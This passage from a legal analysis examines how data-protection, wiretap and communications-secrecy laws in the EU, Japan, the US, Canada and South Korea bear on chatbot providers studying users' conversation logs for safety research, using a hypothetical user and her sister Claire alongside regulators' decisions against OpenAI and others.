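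Asking a parent for consent can itself endanger the child. A parent who is asked for permission to study conversations about self-harm learns that the child may have had one, and some children write to a chatbot because a parent is hurting them. Under the GDPR's explanatory notes, parental consent should not be necessary for counselling services offered directly to children, such as helplines, but this doesn't clearly cover a chatbot provider's research on its logs.

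Researchers can sometimes use families' data without informing them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a university team studies reports of suspected child abuse without telling the children or parents, because the people accused would object and make the research impossible. The team has ethical approval, pseudonymises the reports and keeps them for a limited time. This exception covers only data that researchers obtain from someone other than the person concerned, so a provider could not simply rely on it for its own users.

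Japan's act has had no specific rules for children. Under the 2026 amendment, a company that needs to notify someone under 16 or get their consent must in principle go through a parent or other legal representative, according to A&O Shearman. Children will also be able to demand deletion without showing that the company broke the law, and companies will have to give primary consideration to the child's best interests. These rules take effect by July 2028. They may undermine the idea that typing in a diagnosis amounts to consent, since a 14-year-old will generally be unable to consent alone.

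In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13, so it does not cover the 14-year-old. A service aimed at children needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A general service needs this consent once it actually knows that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and most companies had to comply by April 2026. A company now needs separate parental consent to give a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission stated that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral. The amended rule also bans keeping children's data indefinitely.

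### Learning a user's age from conversations

All these rules assume that the provider knows who is a child. It may have only a date of birth entered at sign-up, which a child can easily falsify. Conversations are often more revealing, since a user might mention homework or a teacher, but the provider has to analyse everyone's chats to find such clues, including those of the children it wants to protect. The resulting age estimate is also new personal data. Under COPPA, learning that a user is under 13 triggers the duty to obtain parental consent, which gives a company a reason to avoid finding out users' ages.

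The estimates are also unreliable. In Zaman and Garimella's study, a language model inferred age far less accurately than country or gender. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 users are under 16, and a better detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the older users. It would find 4,500 children, miss 500, and flag 4,750 users aged 16 or over.

For a safety study, the wrongly flagged users matter little, because leaving them out doesn't harm them. The 500 missed children would still make up about 0.55% of the remaining 90,750 users. Excluding everyone who appears to be under 16 is therefore a useful precaution, but some children would remain in the data. The study also couldn't show how the chatbot treats teenagers in crisis. A provider could study them separately with their consent and their parents' consent, but that study would miss children who are afraid of their parents.

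### The sister

Claire has no account and accepted no terms. The GDPR doesn't apply to the woman's decision to mention her, because it exempts people who handle personal data for purely personal purposes. The exemption doesn't cover the provider. *Lindenapotheke* confirms that information about another person's health is protected too.

A provider that obtains personal data from someone else normally has to inform the person concerned, unless this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair research. The EDPB wants controllers to use these exceptions sparingly and to publish general information instead. The provider knows only Claire's first name and a family tie. To find her, it would have to ask the woman or search for Claire, and so collect more data about both of them. HÄRTING describes a similar problem in online pharmacies, where asking for a third person's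 consent can require the customer to reveal that person's name.

Telling Claire could also harm the woman, who stopped taking lithium and has kept this from her sister. The EDPB describes researchers who interview victims of domestic violence without informing the alleged abusers, because informing them could endanger the victims. Those researchers have a statutory duty of secrecy, which a chatbot provider usually lacks. Even if the provider need not inform Claire, it still needs an Article 9 exception to use her diagnosis.

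When a company puts someone's details into a chatbot, that person is more likely to find out. In 2026, an employee of the Japanese fitness company RIZAP uploaded clients' health data to an AI service that the company had not approved. The incident affected 210 members of one health-insurance society, according to 三宅法律事務所 (2026). The employee deleted the chat history and switched off training, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had not trained on the data. RIZAP reported the incident to the PPC and began contacting the people affected. The company had their contact details and a legal duty to protect their data. Claire's sister has no such duty, and the provider has no address for Claire.

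Claire's rights depend on where she lives:

| Place | What the provider needs to use her diagnosis | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | A legal ground and an Article 9 exception | Access, and deletion or an end to the use in many cases |
| Osaka | Her consent to acquire it, or an exception | Access, and deletion if the provider acquired it unlawfully |
| Washington | Her consent, or exempt research | Access and deletion, including from backups |
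| Ohio | Usually nothing specific | Very little, since the provider promised her nothing |

Japan's rule creates a problem before any research begins, because Claire did not type the message and so has not consented. The PPC made clear in its 2023 notice to OpenAI that the rule protects non-users. A company that only stores customers' files can argue that it doesn't handle the personal data in them, but Miyake doubts that this argument works for generative AI providers, which may examine logs for maintenance, monitoring and safety testing. If the provider pseudonymises the conversation, Claire loses her rights of access and deletion over that copy, because the APPI doesn't apply those rights to pseudonymously processed information.

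Washington's law is even stricter, as written. Without consent, a company may collect health data to provide a service only if the person described in the data requested that service. Claire didn't request the service, so the provider arguably breaks the law by storing her diagnosis, even if it never studies the conversation. She would have to show that the data can reasonably be linked to her, which may be difficult if the log contains only her first name.

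The most practical protection is to remove other people's health details before anyone studies the text. Researchers in the crisis study need to know that the woman stopped taking lithium, but not that Claire is bipolar. Ordinary redaction software may miss the sentence about Claire, so the provider would need a tool that recognises mentions of relatives and illnesses. In Lyon, even running that tool requires an exception.

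## Wiretap and communications-secrecy laws

Wiretap and secrecy laws, mostly written for telephones and letters, protect a conversation from outsiders, whereas data-protection law regulates what a company does with data it holds. How wiretap and secrecy laws apply to a chatbot depends on the provider's role. A party to a conversation may normally read what the other party wrote to it. A company that carries messages between other people has to keep them secret, and a company that listens in without permission may be committing a crime.

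The same provider can have any of these roles:

| What the woman does | Provider's likely role | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Types into the provider's own app | Party | Wiretap laws rarely prevent a study of the chat |
| Asks a pharmacy's chatbot, which runs on the provider's model, about lithium | The pharmacy's tool, or an eavesdropper | In California, the answer may depend on what the provider could do with the chat |
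| Emails her sister through the provider's mail service, which has a built-in AI assistant | Carrier | In Europe and Japan, secrecy rules protect the email |

### The federal Wiretap Act

The central provision of the U.S. Wiretap Act, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a private communication, punishable by up to five years in prison. A private party to a communication may intercept it, as may anyone with one party's prior consent. Neither exception applies if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy).

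The woman in Ohio addressed her message to the provider's chatbot, so the provider is a party to the communication. The timing of the study also helps the provider. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the federal appeals court for the western states held that an interception has to happen during transmission, but the safety team would open a stored log six weeks later. Ohio's wiretap law also requires only one party's consent.

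Consent to interception can be implied. According to the Justice Department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, its Criminal Division accepts implied consent when the interception protects an institution or a person, goes no further than necessary, and follows notice to one of the parties. That reasoning fits abuse monitoring better than research.

A separate exception covers what a communication service must do to operate or to protect the provider's rights and property. A public telephone company may monitor random calls only for mechanical or quality checks. The act sets no such limit for text, so it doesn't prevent a chatbot provider from taking a random sample.

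### California's all-party rule

The California Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter than federal law. Section 631 prohibits reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, using information obtained that way, and helping someone else do either. Users can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, which makes the law attractive for class actions.

California courts exempt the parties to a conversation from Section 631. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man who recorded his own telephone call and later played it to others did not violate the section, because people know that the person they are talking to is listening. But in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), where a woman let someone else secretly listen to a call with her ex-husband, the California Supreme Court held that the listener could be liable.

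A separate section forbids even a participant in a confidential conversation from secretly recording it. A chatbot user who can scroll back through her saved messages would struggle to argue that she didn't know the conversation was recorded.

Lawsuits over providers' own apps therefore tend to involve third parties. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 a ChatGPT user sued OpenAI, alleging that tracking code on its website sent conversation topics and email addresses to Meta and Google in real time. A day later, another plaintiff made similar allegations against xAI, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*. On this theory, the provider is liable for helping an eavesdropper, even though it is a party to the conversation. A provider that sent chats to an outside research firm in real time could face the same claim. Sending stored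 copies later would be safer under this law.

### When a shop's chatbot runs on the provider's model

Suppose a woman in California asks an online pharmacy's chatbot what happens if she stops taking lithium. She thinks she is writing to the pharmacy, but an AI company's model reads the question and writes the answer.

Judges disagree about whether that company is an eavesdropper. Under the "extension" test, a vendor that merely provides a tool is part of the business that uses it, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. It becomes a third party only if it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is a third party if it could use the data that way, even if it doesn't.

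The best-known ruling on AI software is *Ambriz v. Google*, from February 2025. Google's software assisted with other companies' customer-service calls, and callers sued under Section 631. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. Google's terms let it train AI on the calls only if its business customer agreed. The law firm Pearl Cohen says the court took this as proof that Google had the capability. A contract that restricts what a vendor does with the calls may therefore not protect the vendor.

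*Eliza Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is closer to the pharmacy example because the software itself spoke to the customer. Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card details to ConverseNow's AI assistant. The company argued that it was a party to the call because the call went to its own servers. The court disagreed because Taylor believed she was talking to Domino's. ConverseNow also advertised on its website that its system learned from millions of conversations a month, so the court treated the company as a third party.

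The court preferred the capability test because Section 631 already has a separate clause that punishes using intercepted information. If the clause against reading messages in transit also required the vendor to use the data, the clause on use would add almost nothing. The objection to this test is that nearly any company that stores data could use it for something.

Later rulings have mostly gone against vendors whose software learns from conversations. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, another California court applied the capability test to call-analysis software, according to Farley and Saladrigas's *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026). In August 2026, a judge let users' claims against the transcription service Otter.ai proceed under both California's law and the federal act. The complaint plausibly alleged that Otter used recordings to develop its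 own models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law* (2026) finds clues in that decision about the pending cases over ChatGPT and Grok. The comparison is limited, though, because Otter transcribes conversations between people, whereas ChatGPT's users write to ChatGPT.

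These are early rulings, in which judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Vendors have also won several cases about chat software because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the vendor used the chats for anything except serving its client.

Federal law is also more favourable to vendors. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), a patient sued over AI software that transcribed and analysed her calls to a dental office. A court in Illinois dismissed her claim because the act exempts communication services acting in the ordinary course of business. Cahoy (2026) notes that the court regarded refining the AI with call data as at least incidental to the service. The court did not decide who counted as a party to the call.

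Plaintiffs in federal court also have to show a concrete injury. In *Thele v. Google*, decided in July 2026, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. According to the lawyer Vivian Wen, the judge found that they had identified what Gemini could have read, but not what it actually read. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that a 2025 appeals ruling, *Popa*, creates the same difficulty for cases like *Ambriz*, because the court found no injury in routine tracking that collected nothing embarrassing or private. That is an obstacle for someone who was ordering a pizza, but a woman who could show that strangers had studied her message about lithium would have a much stronger case.

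The pharmacy's logs are therefore riskier for safety research than the provider's own. If the provider studies them for its own purposes, it loses its best defence under the extension test and confirms under the other test that it is capable of such use. Waiting six weeks may not help, because if the model's original reading of the message was an unlawful interception, using the information later is a separate violation. A provider that answers the question and keeps nothing has a better defence, but it has no logs to study. The pharmacy could solve the problem by naming the AI company and the research before the chat begins and getting the customer's agreement.

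### The Stored Communications Act

Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits who else may see a message once a provider has stored it. The act covers electronic communication services and remote computing services. According to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report, the first kind lets users send or receive messages, and the second offers the public computer storage or processing.

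The act leaves a provider free to read what it stores. In the text published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, the act's ban on unauthorised access doesn't apply to conduct that the provider authorises. Congress aimed the ban at intruders and left contracts and other laws to protect users' privacy from the provider. However, a covered provider may not knowingly disclose the contents to outsiders. Exceptions include consent, emergencies that threaten someone's life, and disclosures necessary to run the service.

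If the act covers the chatbot, the safety team in Ohio can study the woman's conversation in-house, but would normally need her consent to give the text to a university for its own project. It is less clear whether the provider can share the text with a contractor who grades replies on its instructions, because it would have to argue that the grading is part of running the service. The ban on disclosure covers only the contents of conversations, so the provider can publish statistics about how often its chatbot fails.

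Most published opinion favours applying the act to chatbots. Brookings lists OpenAI among the companies that the 1986 act covers. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, although only a computer answers. She also relies on the surveillance-law experts Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the act's history that a prompt qualifies even when no second person receives it. A federal agent cited the act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, which suggests that the government agrees, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have reused a template.

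There are three arguments on the other side, and courts have accepted the first two for other kinds of company.

The first objection is that a message can be an electronic communication even if its recipient isn't a communication service. In a 2005 case against the airline JetBlue, a federal court held that a company doesn't become such a service by running a website where customers write to it. A chatbot provider similarly replies to its users and doesn't carry their messages to anyone else. Pfefferkorn's cases about browsers don't fully answer this objection. Classifying the provider as a remote computing service is a better answer, because the user sends it text to process.

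The second argument relies on a condition in the act, which protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider isn't authorised to access them for any purpose other than storage or processing. In a 2024 murder case involving Snap and Meta, the California Court of Appeal held that the act didn't cover the companies at all because they could access and use customers' information for their own business. By this logic, the act also wouldn't cover a chatbot provider whose policy allows research and training, and the woman would lose protection against disclosure because the provider had given itself permission to study her chats.

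In *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, Pell and Salgado (2024) condemn the ruling for upsetting decades of settled understanding. The digital-rights group EFF urged the state's Supreme Court to overturn it. These critics have the stronger policy argument, since email companies have always scanned messages for spam and viruses, and few people would want users to lose their privacy because of that scanning. But a panel that thought the act probably covers many chatbots also warned that a court could decide otherwise because of the act's outdated definitions, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

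The third argument relies on the act's consent exception, which lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, just as anyone who receives a letter may show it to a friend. If the provider is the recipient of the woman's message, as it would argue under the Wiretap Act, it could claim the right to consent itself. A court might well reject this argument because it would leave chatbot users with almost no protection, but the provider's two positions are hard to reconcile.

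### Assistants inside email and messaging

In Europe, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 prohibits listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting other people's communications without the consent of the users concerned. The rule covers public communication services. In 2019, the Court of Justice held that Gmail was not such a service because Google didn't itself carry the signals over the internet. From December 2020, a new EU telecoms code widened the definition to include webmail and messaging apps.

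The code defines these as services through which a limited number of people exchange information and choose who receives it. Its explanatory notes exclude ordinary websites. The woman in Lyon is the only person in her conversation with the chatbot, so the provider is not normally bound by secrecy under these rules. Her internet company is not allowed to read her message in transit, but the chatbot provider is the recipient, and the GDPR applies once the provider has the message.

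The result changes if Claire emails her sister about their diagnoses and an assistant in the mail service summarises the exchange. Two people are now communicating, and the mail company is their carrier. Because the directive requires consent from the users concerned, her sister's click on "summarise" is a doubtful basis for keeping Claire's words for research. French law requires a mail or messaging company to get the user's express consent, renewed at least once a year, before software analyses correspondence for advertising, statistics or service improvement. It exempts sorting messages and detecting spam, but not safety research in general.

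If the woman instead copies Claire's email into a separate chatbot, nobody has intercepted it, because the woman received the email and passed it on herself. Claire then has to rely on the data-protection rules for people mentioned in chats.

Japanese law makes a similar distinction. The constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and Article 4 of the Telecommunications Business Act applies this protection to communications handled by telecommunications businesses, including foreign companies that serve people in Japan. The main concern is companies that carry messages between other people. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, the provider is one of the two parties, so studying its chat with a user in Osaka wouldn't usually breach secrecy.

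For an assistant built into a messaging app, Article 4 is much stricter than the APPI. It protects the text of a message, the time it was sent, and the identities of the people communicating. Under the communications ministry's guidelines, automated scanning can be a breach even if no person reads the messages. Consent has to be specific and clear, so general terms of service are normally not enough. Employees of a telecommunications business who violate secrecy can go to prison.

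In the United States, the same situation falls under the wiretap laws. In 2013, a federal judge allowed a case over Gmail's scanning to proceed, rejecting Google's argument that people without Gmail accounts had consented just by exchanging emails with people who had them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). *Thele* concerned a newer form of the same practice, but its outcome depended on the lack of a proven injury, so it leaves the question of the other person's consent open.

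### Can users expect confidentiality?

A conversation that is protected from eavesdropping can still be used as evidence in court. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). In one case, social-media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued them over his mental health.

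The leading ruling is *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized from his home about 31 documents recording those exchanges, and his lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected them. Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, rejected the claim in a written opinion for three reasons: Claude is not a lawyer, the conversations were not confidential, and Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice at his lawyers' direction.

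The second reason matters most for chat logs. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their inputs and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not have had a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The opinion doesn't discuss whether users could refuse training, so it's unclear whether switching training off, as the woman did, would make a difference. The opinion concerns what prosecutors may read and doesn't decide whether the company may study the chats.

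Other courts may not take such a broad view. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio held that people can reasonably expect privacy in their emails even though the email company can read them. Police therefore need a warrant to get the emails from the company. If judges extend that reasoning to chatbots, the woman's conversation would have some protection from the police, though still no privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists a ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, that protected material someone had prepared with AI for a lawsuit. That protection wouldn't help someone who confides in a chatbot about her health, because it covers preparation for litigation.

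OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" in 2025, arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The best legal support for the idea is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy because patients won't speak openly if a court may later hear what they said. People who feel suicidal have the same reason not to tell a chatbot. A privilege would also benefit OpenAI by sparing it many demands for users' records.

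In *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff cites, the law professor Ira Robbins opposes the proposal. He argues that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot has no licence that could be revoked. Supporters could answer that lawmakers can impose duties on the provider instead, and a narrow privilege for mental-health conversations would be easier to defend than one covering every request to a chatbot.

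Any such law would also have to deal with safety research. A privilege stops courts from demanding a conversation, but usually only if the conversation was confidential. If providers kept the right to let staff and contractors read chats, opponents in a lawsuit could argue, as prosecutors did against Heppner, that the chats weren't confidential. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that specified safety work doesn't end the privilege, but they would then have to decide which studies qualify and who may read the text.

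## What data-protection authorities have said and ordered

Data-protection authorities have dealt with chatbot conversations several times since 2021, mostly in cases about training. In the decisions and statements described here, they did not judge a safety study like the one planned for the woman's conversation, but they applied rules on notice, consent and sensitive data that such a study must also meet.

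### Italy's case against OpenAI

In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports about the leak, and on 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists nine conditions the Garante set for lifting the ban. Among other things, OpenAI had to tell users and non-users how it trained on their data, stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training, and introduce age checks. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice and added an opt-out from training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

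In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The case covered training and how OpenAI ran the service, including its failure to report the leak to the Garante, but not abuse monitoring or research.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground for training before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company produced written assessments but could not prove it had made them by the launch. A safety team that wants to rely on legitimate interest should therefore record its reasoning before it opens any logs.

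The Garante also criticised the privacy policy because users could hardly tell that a purpose as general as improving the service included training a generative model. It would be just as hard for the woman to guess from such wording that researchers might study her remarks about lithium.

Whether legitimate interest can justify training on chats remained open. The Garante sent that question to the Irish authority.

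### The lead-authority rule

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company that handles data across several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main establishment. If a company has no establishment in the EU, the authority in any EU country may act against it to protect people there.

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante imposed its fine almost nine months later. It argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before 15 February, and sent only the continuing ones to the DPC.

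On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome rejected this argument and annulled the whole decision. Law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which authorities elsewhere must hand over all undecided cases when a company gains an EU establishment. The court added that jurisdiction can't depend on whether a violation is finished or continuing, because a judge would then have to examine the merits before deciding which authority has jurisdiction.

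OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal. The court considered only this one and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The Garante's findings therefore have no legal force, but no court has found them wrong.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to those allegations now. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish DPC to take them up. According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out that the court never said Ireland could punish conduct from before February 2024, so perhaps no authority can. They also warn that other foreign companies could copy this approach by launching without an EU establishment, waiting for investigations to begin, and then opening a subsidiary in the country with the most convenient regulator. The Court of Justice has not settled the point, and the Rome judgment is only a first-instance ruling.

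If a new study used ChatGPT logs, the woman in Lyon could complain to France's CNIL, but the Irish DPC would lead the case. Other authorities could object to its draft decision, and the EDPB would settle any dispute. A national authority can act alone if a case substantially affects only people in its own country, if the lead authority declines the case, or if it needs to take urgent temporary measures. A study using logs from people across Europe would rarely meet the first condition.

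### What providers must tell users

While the Italian case was running, other European authorities opened their own investigations into ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce's May 2024 report gives only "preliminary views". Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the one that matters most for chat logs, which is that even if users can opt out, OpenAI should make sure they are "clearly and demonstrably informed" that it may train on what they type.

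The taskforce also held that a company can't pass its responsibility on to users. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, this rules out a clause in the terms of use that makes users answerable for what they enter. A provider therefore couldn't defend its handling of Claire's diagnosis by saying that her sister shouldn't have typed it. The taskforce was writing about training and running the service, but it based this view on the GDPR's general principle of fairness, which applies equally to research.

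### Ordinary and sensitive chats in Belgium

On 17 November 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données (APD) published a decision about an unnamed app for creating personalised chatbots. Users had complained that the company trained its models on their conversations without a valid legal ground. The outcome differs for two kinds of conversation, according to the APD's summary, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*.

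For ordinary chats, the company could rely on legitimate interest. The authority accepted that the company needed the data to make the chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, that users could reasonably expect this, and that the company had safeguards. For chats that reveal health, sexual orientation, religion or other sensitive matters, the company needed explicit consent, which it didn't have. It had also told users too little about how it used both kinds of chats.

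The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to correct its handling of sensitive chats. If it misses that deadline, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two violations, or €730,000 for a full year's delay. Both sides have 30 days to appeal.

This decision supports safety teams' use of ordinary conversations. If users can expect a company to train on their chats to improve its replies, they can probably also expect it to check for bad replies. But the woman's message contains health data, so the order would prevent a company from training on it without her explicit consent. A research team might still use one of the research exceptions in national law, which the authority had no reason to consider in a case about product improvement.

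The company also has to distinguish sensitive chats from ordinary ones. The Belgian authority's division works best for a company that sorts conversations as they arrive, because of the *Meta* ruling on mixed datasets.

### Japan's warning to OpenAI

In June 2023, Japan's PPC issued a warning to OpenAI. *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), by the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai, describes it as the first of its kind. Most of the warning concerns data collected for training. The PPC told OpenAI to avoid collecting sensitive data, reduce whatever it collected anyway, and delete or de-identify any that remained before building a training dataset. OpenAI also had to publish in Japanese, for both users and non-users, its purposes for using personal data.

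In one clause, the PPC told OpenAI not to handle sensitive data without a legitimate reason when it appears in the prompts of users who have opted out of training. The Japanese verb covers any handling of the data, not just training. The woman in Osaka switched training off and typed in her diagnosis, so the clause appears to apply to a study of her message, even though she consented to the provider acquiring that information.

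The PPC did not define what counts as a legitimate reason. Answering a user's question must be one, and preventing an imminent suicide probably is. A safety team could argue that research into dangerous answers is another, but the PPC has given no guidance on this. The safest course is to keep the research to users who haven't opted out, at least when messages contain sensitive data. The warning was addressed only to OpenAI and isn't a binding order, but it shows other providers what the PPC expects.

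The day it announced the warning, the PPC also cautioned businesses that use chatbots. A company may be breaking the law if it enters customers' personal data without their consent and the provider uses the data for anything other than producing the reply. The PPC's example is training, but its wording would also cover research. If a clinic entered a patient's diagnosis without consent and the provider then used that log for a safety study, the clinic could be in breach.

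### Messages that AI agents can reach

On 4 December 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) published its strongest statement so far on private messages and AI. Users can now connect AI agents to their email and messaging accounts, which gives the agents access to everything other people have written to those users. Several companies had planned to train their models on data from these accounts but have now committed not to, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it does not comply with the GDPR.

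The DPC's statement covers only private communications that a company obtains through an agent or a similar personalised tool. If Claire emails her sister about their diagnoses and an agent reads the email, the statement clearly applies. It probably doesn't apply to a message typed directly to a chatbot, since the user is writing to the provider's own system. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, which suggests that it doesn't consider all training on users' data unlawful.

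The DPC expressly limited the statement to training. It did not say whether a company may study the same emails for safety research or scan them for abuse. On sensitive data, the DPC said only that companies may not train on it without fully complying with the GDPR, and that several had promised not to use it at all.

The DPC named no company and cited no article of the GDPR in its statement, which isn't a formal decision and can't be appealed. It says it will take further action where necessary. The DPC has obtained results this way before. In 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts, a pause that lasted almost a year, and X gave up training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts after the DPC took it to court. The DPC had even stronger reasons to intervene this time, because emails and direct messages are private, while the earlier cases involved public posts.

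### Canada: a proportionate use without valid consent

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities published their findings on ChatGPT in May 2026. They examined how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including its use of users' conversations. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) treats whether a use is proportionate as a separate question from whether users have consented to it, though companies often conflate the two.

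The authorities found OpenAI's use of chats proportionate. They accepted that the company needed some real conversations to make answers more relevant and safer. It had used only a small subset, separated the chats from accounts, removed some identifiers with software, and let account holders opt out. The software missed sensitive details such as opinions, but the authorities found that the measures together reduced the risk enough.

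The authorities found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent under the federal law or those of British Columbia and Alberta. OpenAI argued that people who typed personal information after seeing its notices had given implied consent. The authorities replied that it needed express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and users might not expect this use of them. OpenAI showed its short warning against sharing sensitive information only once, and people using ChatGPT without an account saw it after they had sent their first message.

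Good safeguards therefore did not make up for the missing consent. A European provider could cite them to support a claim of legitimate interest, but Canadian law generally requires some form of consent unless an exception applies.

The Canadian authorities came closest to addressing the planned crisis study when they discussed the research exception to consent. They agreed that OpenAI might be able to rely on it in appropriate circumstances, after a case-by-case assessment. Under the federal act, a company may use personal information without consent for statistics or scholarly research if it can't achieve its purpose otherwise, keeps the information confidential, cannot practicably obtain consent, and informs the Commissioner beforehand. A chatbot provider would struggle to show that obtaining consent is impracticable, since it can ask every user through its app.

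The findings also record a statement by OpenAI that could help the woman. OpenAI told the regulators that it uses conversations to improve its services and conduct research "unless a user has opted out". If that is accurate, switching off training would also keep a user's chats out of research. OpenAI doesn't say this clearly in its help pages, but a Canadian user could cite the statement.

OpenAI refused to let investigators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons, so they relied on its written answers, interviews with employees and their own tests of ChatGPT as users. The federal office considers the complaint conditionally resolved, partly because of a new tool that masks identifying details. OpenAI's evidence that the tool works included internal tests on a public benchmark and 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts. Synthetic excerpts may be easier to redact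 than real conversations.

The provincial authorities were less satisfied, mainly because of the data OpenAI had collected from websites. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists the complaint as unresolved in British Columbia and Alberta, and as unresolved in Quebec on the issue of consent. OpenAI promised to show its warning before a signed-out user's first message and to report to the authorities quarterly until it has met all its commitments.

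### South Korea: private chats in a public chatbot

The South Korean company Scatter Lab ran apps that analysed users' KakaoTalk messages and told them how their partners felt about them. It used those messages, from about 600,000 people, to build Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student, which it released in December 2020. Users noticed that Iruda sometimes repeated what looked like real names and addresses, and the company withdrew it within weeks.

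In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (then about $90,000). The company had used messages from its relationship-advice apps in a chatbot. Its privacy policy mentioned "developing new services", and the company treated logging in as agreement. The Commission decided that people seeking relationship advice could not have expected this use of their messages. Some of the messages were written by partners and friends who had never used the apps.

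Most of the case concerned training, but one part bears on research. Scatter Lab had also posted AI code and more than 1,400 lines of real conversation on the developer site GitHub. It had removed surnames but left in some first names, places and relationships. Korean law lets companies share pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent, but not if the data contain details that others could use to identify someone. The Commission found that the post broke this rule. A safety team that published the woman's conversation with her surname removed but Valbrune left in would make the same mistake.

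### The FTC's questions about companion chatbots

In September 2025, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers when used as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Commission issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so they did not forbid or approve any use of conversations.

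The Commission's questions are still the clearest example of an authority asking about monitoring rather than training. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they enforce their age limits, and how they use or share what people say in conversations. Harm after release is hard to measure without looking at some conversations, so a company that looks at none to protect privacy may have little to report. A company that reads a great many also has to explain why it does so.

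### What the authorities can do

The three systems give their authorities very different powers:

| Authority | After a first violation | Stronger measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection authorities | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Bans on using data, and orders to delete them |
| Japan's PPC | Guidance or a recommendation; surcharges by July 2028 | Binding orders, with criminal penalties for ignoring them |
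| U.S. Federal Trade Commission | Usually a settlement or order, without a fine | Deletion of data and models, and civil penalties for breaking an order |

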